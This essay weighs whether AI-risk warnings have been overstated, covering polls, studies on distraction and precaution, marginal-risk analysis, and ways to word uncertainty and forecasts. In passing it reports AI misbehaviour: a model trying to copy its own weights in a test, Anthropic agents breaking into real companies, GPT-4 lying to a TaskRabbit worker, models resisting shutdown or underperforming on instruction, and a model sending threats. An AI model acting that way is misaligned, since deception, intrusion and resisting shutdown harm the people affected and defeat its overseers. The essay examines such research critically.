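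Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry who wants more work on AI safety, accepted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that "Doomers" mean what they say. But he argued that a decade of their talk had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. He had already predicted a "boy-who-cried wolf situation". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he feared that nobody would listen when artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) finally arrived. He quoted the writer Casey Mock's verdict that the doomers' forecasts had been wrong "nearly without exception". That essay came out before AI developers disclosed their models' break-ins in the summer of 2026.

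The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wrote that Hubinger's 10% seemed "plucked out of thin air". He also cited the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about extinction may obscure present dangers. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, claimed that the public no longer knows what to believe, but gave no data. Jones also called the existential threat "very real", citing the risk that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

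Ball's complaint about the 10% would be fair even if the figure turned out to be about right, because listeners can't check a probability with no stated method. But it is not a complaint about crying wolf. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will be the outcome Hubinger thought most likely. The track record of extinction forecasts can only contain false alarms, however good the forecasters are, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

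### A search for failed predictions

One supporter of AI safety had often heard that warnings about AI had proved false but had never been shown an example, so they asked people on X to name a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had failed. Nobody named one. Critics mostly pointed to documents that contain no dated forecast, such as the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Others accused Geoffrey Hinton of crying wolf, but his 2023 forecast that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years can't be proved false until 2043.

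This search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the writer's followers already agreed with the writer. The stronger evidence is that the critics whose accusations the writer collected had not cited a failed prediction either, though an example would have helped their case.

The bigger problem is the standard itself, since a claim that overstates a danger would pass the test if it gave no date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates, has repeatedly refused to say when he expects disaster. The writer called this either to his credit or an enormous cop-out. Overstatement by omission would also pass. One account that posts AI safety memes announced that Anthropic had caught its model Claude trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a model, but left out that researchers had set up the experiment in which this happened. That context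 changes how alarming the news is, though defenders replied that every short summary leaves some context out.

The writer did concede some mistakes, mostly about computing thresholds, which are proposals to regulate any model trained with more than a certain number of calculations. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, put models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations in a class that could threaten humanity's existence if their goals went badly wrong. It wanted outside audits of such models, and wanted developers to withdraw any that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". But companies had already released models above the lower limit, including Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download. A protest group, StopAI, reportedly went further and demanded the deletion of every model above 10²³, though the writer could not confirm this.

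The writer is right that a call for regulation is not a prediction, since a small chance of a very large loss can justify a precaution, as Katja Grace argued about false alarms in general. But most people will hear a proposal to withdraw models already in public use as a claim that those models are dangerous now. Those models have not caused a catastrophe, so the lower threshold looks like a false alarm even if nobody meant it as a forecast.

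Critics also claim that people greet every new technology with talk of the apocalypse. At the 2024 conference the investor Sarah Guo said that "everything from trains to electricity" had once counted as the end of the world. The writer found Victorian doctors who feared that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, but no one who expected railways to kill everybody. In 2008 some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would swallow the Earth, but physicists publicly explained why it would not. With AI, some of the most prominent researchers are among those giving the warning. They may be wrong, but their involvement makes the comparison with past panics a poor reason to ignore them.

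The search supports the conclusion that safety advocates have made few dated forecasts of catastrophe that have already failed, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they have exaggerated. The writer did say that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within about ten years, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

The search also left out forecasts of smaller harms, which have a worse record. Many of these forecasts came from politicians and commentators, such as the European commissioner who called deepfakes "an atomic bomb". The public may not distinguish these speakers from safety advocates, who could then lose credibility over claims they never made.

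### From one alarm to the next

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, cautioned in 2023 that that year's alarm about AI could backfire if nothing dramatic followed. This has not happened to campaigners against nuclear weapons, whom people have taken seriously since the 1960s without a nuclear war. But the power of nuclear weapons is not in doubt, while the AI dangers people warned of in 2023 were mostly from systems that nobody had built.

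A few pollsters have repeated their questions often enough to show whether concern about AI has changed. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked again that November, the figure was 43%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows the change by political outlook up to September 2026. Gallup (2026) tracked a broader question, whether AI does more harm than good.

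| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | – | 61% |
| Conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% | – | 44% |
| All adults who think AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |

Ó hÉigeartaigh's caution fits the first two years, as fewer Americans thought AI harmful in 2025 than in 2023, perhaps because nothing terrible had happened or because more of them had found chatbots useful. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that concern had grown by June 2026, before the companies disclosed the break-ins and before Coxon resigned.

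There is little sign that the alarm of 2023 made the public less receptive to later warnings. Coxon's warning reached a huge audience. Soon afterwards, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Even more people might have believed the new warning if there had been no earlier one, and polls can't rule that out because they survey a public that heard both.

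Experts also still took warnings about AI seriously. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe.

The poll figures suggest that politics affects people's concern about AI more than the track record of past warnings does. Liberals and conservatives heard much the same warnings and saw the same predictions come true or fail, yet concern rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly moved among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The apparent effect of three years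 of warnings therefore depends on which group's answers are compared over time.

### Do extinction stories hide present harms?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its complaint about "fearmongering narratives". On this view, an overstated warning does damage even if everyone believes it, because it draws attention away from harms that are already happening.

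*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

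Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The ratings for present harms did not fall consistently:

| Rating of present harms after extinction headlines | Earlier result | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
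| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

The drop of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third experiment. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the third experiment rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points out of 10 in either likelihood or impact. This is decent evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about present harms.

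The experiments are weaker evidence about the critics' main worry. People can rate two dangers as serious at the same time, but newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so extinction could still crowd out fraud or bias there without changing public opinion. The experiments also lasted minutes, while the public has heard these warnings for years. Emma Hoes was more careful than the paper's title when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

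Participants worried more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that the public's top concerns were misinformation, job losses and privacy. Extinction may even get too little attention. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, and almost none of those who expected extinction did.

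These voters still believed the warning, unlike the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", although they too seemed not to respond to it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction to their own lives. The study tested messages on 1,063 people and reports that concern rises more when warnings are about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work in advocacy and communications, so they have a professional interest in finding that better messages help. Some voters may also have told the pollster that extinction was likely without having thought about it much.

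### Believing the warning but not the company

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% must have held both views.

The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 46% from 2023 does not mean that concern rose by 27 points. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's 2023 wording, that AI will end the human race. When YouGov used similarly mild wording in Britain in December 2025, well before Coxon's resignation, 75% were concerned.

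People can distrust a speaker and still believe the warning, because they may have other sources, including academics, news of the break-ins and decades of films. A company's warning about its own product may also persuade people who distrust the company, as a tobacco firm's admission about cancer would. Distrust can even add to the fear, because someone who thinks reckless people control a potentially lethal technology has more reason to worry than someone who trusts them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

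Trust in scientists is a separate question, and there is little evidence on it. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI was not yet a polarised issue. It is hard to attribute this partisan gap to AI forecasts, because people in both parties heard them.

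### Warners who also sell

Companies that warn about AI also sell it, and people could distrust them for that reason alone. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, pointed out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. Investors at those prices want a uniquely powerful technology, and warning that AI could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. Serazio argued that such a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, was harsher and called the companies' warnings "doom trolling".

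Jones also suspects that their proposals for regulation are "regulatory capture", in which established companies support rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

A company's self-interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it does not explain every warning. Coxon had left Anthropic, and Hinton no longer works for Google. Warning customers that a product may kill them is also an unusual way to advertise it. Marcus argues that investors respond to talk of doom by investing billions more. But they had other reasons to invest, such as the popularity of chatbots, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the talk contributed.

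Distrust caused by financial interest should also look different from distrust caused by overclaiming. If people distrust AI companies because they profit from alarm, they should distrust even the companies' modest, accurate warnings, but still trust academics with nothing to sell. If failed predictions are the cause, trust should fall after the failures, for academics as well as companies. Morning Consult found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost trust over the year. Trust in xAI fell most, by 5.5 points, while trust in Google's Gemini rose by six. These figures don't show which explanation is right, because trust in a brand also depends on its products, prices and owner.

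### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers would need to vary the overclaiming and keep everything else the same to show that it has made AI warnings less credible. They could show people a warning from 2023, worded either confidently or cautiously, and tell half of each group that the predicted harm had not happened. Everyone would then read a new warning from the same source and rate separately how much they trusted the source and how likely they thought the new danger was. The researchers could also measure the effect of a source's vested interest by describing the source as an executive to some people and as an academic to others.

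If learning of the failure lowered trust by 0.2 standard deviations more after the confident wording than after the cautious one, an experiment with about 3,100 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than three times as many people.

None of the studies above has this design. The vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues is the closest match on overclaiming, but it was not about AI. Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings about AI, but none that had failed, and they did not measure trust in the source of the warnings. Most of the polls sample different people each time, so they can't show whether anyone who noticed a failed prediction changed their mind.

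Even that experiment might test the wrong people. Roose's remark could be true of a few hundred officials, executives and investors even if it is wrong about the public. Their reactions matter more, and no national poll would detect them. Guo, the investor who brought up trains and electricity, had heard the warnings and was not worried.

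## What evidence should a warning about AI rest on, and how should it be worded?

The more burdensome or irreversible the action a warning calls for, the stronger its evidence should be. A plausible danger is enough reason to ask AI companies to report accidents, but a call for a ban needs good evidence that the harm is real and that the ban would reduce it. The warning should state how likely the harm is, how good the evidence is, and what would prove the warning wrong. It is harder to decide what to do while the evidence is still thin, as it often is for AI.

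### How much evidence is enough?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may impose rules that don't work or that do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for some harms, such as those from AI-made media, but the case for some future dangers depends on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

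In 2025, several AI companies' tests could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, which cost far less than cancelling the release would have.

Some politicians and researchers want a higher standard of evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, partly because it addressed dangers that nobody had yet observed. The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence.

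Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies keep much of it to themselves. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for instance, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure, and many of them have worked for technology companies or taken their money. An unprecedented disaster leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research as a way to delay regulation.

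Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, and may require them to register large models, document their safety tests or report serious incidents. They accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They propose fifteen process rules, including protection for whistleblowers and risk assessments by outsiders.

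Casper and colleagues also answer two objections to such rules. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They reply that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. The second is that the rules would lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

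The distinction is useful, but Casper and colleagues are too quick to assume that process rules are cheap. They call the risk of making the wrong companies register "practically negligible" but don't estimate the cost. They are probably right about a registration form, but outside assessments of every large model could be expensive. The history of tobacco shows that people can use a demand for evidence to delay action, but it doesn't show that everyone who demands evidence is doing so.

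Both sides support rules that produce evidence. Bommasani's group set its high standard only for "highly committal" policy, and it also called for incident reporting and a registry. Casper and colleagues complained that the group gave regulators no particular role in these. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since called more specifically for governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. The two sides still disagree about how long a government should put off a strict rule against a severe danger if the evidence remains poor.

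Under the cost-loss threshold, a warning can call for a cheap precaution on weaker evidence than a ban would need. This suggests that campaigners should say which action they want. "AI could help terrorists" may be a good reason to check who orders dangerous genetic material but not to close a laboratory.

### Do governments often act on false alarms?

People who want a high standard of evidence often fear that governments will otherwise regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this fear in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* by examining 88 cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting. They counted only four as real false alarms, in which regulators had acted on a suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger did not exist.

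Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later published the full list. The cases divide as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| People raised an alarm but nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
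| Removing one danger could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulators acted on a false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, the irradiation of food, and a disease of maize.

The swine flu case shows how much the choice of precaution matters. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve American soldiers, one of whom died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every new strain scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of reports linking it to a rare nerve disease. By then they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths.

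One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the disease control agency and a few others rejected the idea in private because they thought distribution would take too long. They may have been right about the delay, but the evidence that justified making the vaccine did not necessarily justify injecting it into 200 million people. The committee never properly debated the two decisions separately.

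The count has serious weaknesses as evidence about regulators. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria could label a danger "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the researchers had treated some ambiguous statistical associations as proof of causation and some deliberately cautious official assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that the classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might get a different total.

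The 32 undecided cases could also change the result. If regulators had acted in all of them and every danger turned out not to exist, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. The Scientific Alliance, a campaign group, made a weaker criticism in an article published by Cambridge Network. It complained that Hansen and Tickner considered the safety of the MMR vaccine undecided, but the pair had written that large studies found no link with autism.

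A bigger problem is that the 88 cases are accusations, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, so the count shows at most that those critics were often wrong. To measure how often regulators act on false alarms, researchers would need a random sample of precautionary rules. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but they did not count missed dangers in the same way.

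The study also did not count exaggeration of real dangers. It lists a scare over contraceptive pills, apparently the British one of 1995, as a real danger, although the headline figure of a 100% increase in risk had made it sound far larger than it was. The MMR scare also did harm without any regulation, because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. The study is a good reason to doubt claims that regulators constantly chase imaginary dangers, but it offers much less reassurance about the effects of overstated warnings.

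### Harm compared with what?

A warning about AI should also estimate marginal risk, or what AI adds to the existing danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divided the task into six steps. They were studying open models, which anyone can download and run, and worked through two examples:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of people without consent |
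|---|---|---|
| 1. Say who might do what | Hackers, from individuals to governments, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used Photoshop, and one automated service had made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
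| 4. Look for evidence of added harm | No known case of malicious success | Non-experts can make images far more easily, and there are documented victims |
| 5. Ask how well people could defend against it | Defenders can use the same models | Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing existing models, even if new ones have safeguards |

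Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left some steps incomplete. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the danger, though the omissions did not make the studies wrong. Some of the researchers had a stake in the subject because they worked for organisations that release open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

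Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software in one competition, and that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in their attacks. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that their finding assumed the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, so anyone who quotes it today can check whether that assumption still holds.

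The answer also depends on what AI is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several comparisons, including with a world without AI and with a world in which companies keep their models under their own control. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a growing danger. Suppose each new model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1.1. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times as high. A warning should therefore compare AI with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous model.

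Waiting for evidence of marginal risk can also become an excuse for inaction, even though a risk that hasn't been measured may still be large. Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risks. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't reveal dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't compare the risks of releasing a model with the benefits.

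### What a chimpanzee can teach AI researchers

Some of the most alarming claims about AI concern "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They take the danger seriously and say this is why the research should be more rigorous.

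The ape sign-language studies produced wonderful stories, such as that of Washoe, a chimpanzee who saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace began with similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. Funding for such research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

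Summerfield and colleagues find that many studies of AI scheming rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerate what their results mean. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 is said to have hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and to have falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf.

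The missing controls matter more, because without them researchers can't rule out more ordinary explanations. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They treated this as a warning that models may hide their abilities during safety tests. But the same result would appear if models tend to follow instructions.

Other studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to let itself be shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as a choice between two desserts. Suppose a model ignores the shutdown instruction in 7 of 100 runs. If it also ignores the equivalent dessert instruction in 7 of 100, the experiment shows that conflicting instructions confuse it. If it ignores the dessert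 instruction in only 1 of 100, something about shutdown makes a difference, and the alarming explanation becomes more plausible.

Researchers can reasonably publish a single case, because one well-documented case can establish that a model is capable of something. The team that reported a model lying about an illegal share trade called the result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often it would happen. Later writers often leave out the qualification that a single case can't show how common the behaviour is.

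The criticism about motives has limits too. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance is no guide to how he behaves offstage. The comparison is weaker when an AI agent has working access to the internet, because its actions can then have real effects. Anthropic's models broke into real companies while pursuing an assigned task in what they described as a simulation. The break-ins were real, though "scheming" would be the wrong word for them. Anthropic then reran parts of those tests with altered evidence, which is the kind of comparison Summerfield and colleagues had asked for.

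People who warn about AI can describe what a model did, how often and under what conditions, without claiming to know why. "The model sent a threat in 30 of 100 runs of a scenario designed to elicit one" is a stronger basis for action than "the model wants to survive", because another laboratory can repeat the test.

### How likely, and how sure?

A warning that gives a probability should separately describe the quality of the evidence behind it. Someone who gives a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe may have asked a few colleagues, while someone who gives the same chance of a fair die landing on six has excellent evidence. New information should change the AI estimate far more easily.

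The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for the likelihood of an outcome and another for confidence in the finding, which depends on the evidence and on how far experts agree. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* gives examples of the same practice from an American government climate report, which called an increase in extreme heat "virtually certain" and added "high confidence" in brackets. A 2015 directive for American intelligence analysts also separates likelihood from confidence, but it forbids analysts to put both in one sentence, in case readers confuse them.

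Doctors and medical researchers often use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results, or participants who differ from the people the advice is for. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

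Under these rules, the estimate that online advertisements cut some groups' turnout by 17 points would start with a low rating because nobody assigned the advertisements at random, and its imprecision would lower the rating further. The finding that personal data adds less than half a point to a chatbot's persuasiveness would start with a high rating. A reviewer might lower that rating to moderate when applying the finding to elections, since people who agree to take a survey differ from voters who receive an unwanted message.

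GRADE is less useful for dangers that have not happened yet. Nobody can run a randomised trial of human extinction, so almost every claim about it would get the lowest rating, whether it came from careful analysis or a guess. The IPCC's approach suits such claims better because it lets experts consider theory and models as well as trials.

All these systems use words, and the same word can mean different things. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the scales of the IPCC, the European Food Safety Authority and NATO. The last row below adds the American intelligence scale:

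| Organisation | "Likely" | The next step up |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | "Very likely": 90–100% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | "Very likely": 90–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | "Highly likely": more than 90% |
| American intelligence agencies | 55–80% | "Very likely": 80–95% |

An event with an 85% chance is therefore "likely" to the first three organisations and "very likely" to American intelligence analysts.

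Readers who have never seen these tables differ even more. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, summarises tests by the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues of how people interpret the IPCC's terms. People's interpretations often disagreed with the official meanings, and giving them the conversion table helped only slightly. They also underestimated the probabilities that experts meant by high-probability terms and overestimated those meant by low-probability terms.

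That second error is a particular problem for warnings about rare disasters. If an expert calls a catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning a 1% chance, readers may think of 15% or 20%. They could then accuse the expert of exaggerating a danger he or she had tried to play down. *Verbal probabilities* adds that an outcome's severity can affect how people interpret such phrases.

According to the same paper, many doctors and intelligence analysts still prefer words to numbers because they worry that a number will look more precise than their knowledge is. A range such as "between 1% and 10%, and the evidence is poor" deals with most of that worry, because readers can see how vague it is. In the experiments on stated uncertainty, giving a numerical range reduced trust in the source only slightly, at least for facts backed by good data.

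### Forecasts that can fail

Bengio and colleagues write that the use of AI for manipulation is not yet widespread but "may increase as capabilities improve". This is accurate, but no future event could prove it wrong. To be testable, a forecast must specify an event, a place or population, a date and a way of measuring the result. "AI will transform elections" specifies none of these. A testable forecast would be "By 31 December 2028, courts in at least three European Union countries will have annulled a national election because of a deepfake", although it is surely very unlikely to come true.

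Forecasters can then add a probability and have their forecasts scored. The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, and an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

Suppose four people each assess the same ten possible harms from AI, and one of the ten happens:

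| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 90% for every harm | 0.73 |
| Dismissive | 0% for every harm | 0.10 |
| Cautious | 10% for every harm | 0.09 |
| Well informed | 55% for the harm that happens, 5% for each of the others | 0.02 |

The alarmist's squared errors, for example, are nine of 0.9² and one of 0.1², which add up to 7.30 and give a score of 0.73 when divided by ten. The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the events happened, but can't tell which harms are more likely. The well-informed forecaster can, and therefore gets a better score.

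A forecaster who dismisses a rare harm scores almost as well as a cautious one, and the difference is even smaller for rarer events. If one harm in a hundred happens, saying 1% each time gives a Brier score of 0.0099 and saying 0% gives 0.0100, where lower is better. Yet someone who believed the 0% forecast would take no precautions against a disaster that did occur. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% before an event that happens, but only after the disaster, so no scoring rule can quickly identify who is right about rare catastrophes. Scores are more useful for the many smaller events that should come first if a warning is correct, such as a model passing a certain test by a certain date.

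Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so comparisons are fair only when people answer the same ones. Warnings that people heed are also hard to score, but a conditional forecast helps. The nurses' union in the invented example of the triage program could have said, "If hospitals do not check the program's rankings, there is a 60% chance that stroke patients will wait at least four minutes longer." People could then test the forecast against waiting times at any hospitals that don't add the checks, and would leave it unscored if every hospital does.

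Anyone who recommends or opposes a precaution against an unprecedented danger is implicitly judging whether the danger is likely enough to justify it. Some people think that putting numbers on such dangers is meaningless. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote of estimates for highly advanced AI, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." The lack of data does limit how precise an estimate can be, but a rough number, given with its reasons, lets others see the judgment behind a recommendation and argue with it.

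### Advice for writers, and for those who got it wrong

In 2020 the journalist Michael Blastland and four colleagues, including the statistician David Spiegelhalter, published five rules in *Nature* for communicating evidence:

1. Inform people instead of trying to persuade them.
2. Offer balance, but not false balance.
3. Disclose uncertainties.
4. State the quality of the evidence.
5. Anticipate misinformation and answer it in advance.

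The first rule is awkward for people issuing warnings, because warnings are usually meant to get people to act. One solution is to separate the evidence from the recommendation. For example, a campaign group can report that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 12 of 400 tests, then call for its withdrawal in a separate paragraph. Readers who disagree with the withdrawal can still use the test result.

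The fifth rule applies to exaggeration by a warning's supporters as well as to attacks by its opponents. OpenAI could have written in 2019, "We are not saying that GPT-2 is too dangerous to release." Some people would have misquoted the company anyway, but others could have corrected them by pointing to that sentence.

Even careful people make mistakes, and a correction should reach those who believed the original claim. Karen Hao's correction about water use in Chile is a good example because it let readers check the new arithmetic. MIT Sloan's withdrawal of its ransomware paper is much less helpful to a reader who still remembers the 80% figure.

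A correction can also be too vague to be useful. Casper and colleagues complained that five of the seventeen authors on the 2024 article on evidence-based policy had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect. The authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", but did not name the people or the companies. Several authors have since listed such ties in print.

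A useful correction appears wherever the mistake did and states what was wrong, by how much, and whether the conclusion still stands. It also leaves the old figure visible, so that people who search for it find the correction. Critics will quote the admission, but the research on failed replications suggests that admitting a mistake usually damages a person's reputation less than they fear.

### One warning, rewritten

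Here is an invented warning of a common type: "AI can now read your personality and win elections with messages made just for you." It would be hard to test, and it combines a claim about what AI can do with a much bigger one about what it achieves. A version that meets the standards above might read:

> AI chatbots can change people's political opinions. In a randomised study of 76,977 British adults published in 2025, a conversation moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Using personal data to tailor the conversation added only about 0.4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 0.6). We are only moderately confident that personal data adds little in real campaigns too, because the people studied had agreed to take a survey. We know of no evidence that personalised AI messages have decided an election. We see a 10% chance, with low confidence, that personalised messages would gain a campaign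 at least one percentage point more of the vote than its best general AI messages. This forecast applies if a campaign compares the two in a national election, choosing precincts at random, and publishes the result by the end of 2028. We will report the result here, whether or not we were right. Meanwhile, we want independent checks on the accuracy of political chatbots.

The 10% is a placeholder that the warning's publisher would have to defend. The comparison with general messages measures marginal risk, and the request for accuracy checks is modest enough for the evidence to support. If no campaign publishes such a test, which is quite possible, the forecast lapses and the publisher should get no credit for it.

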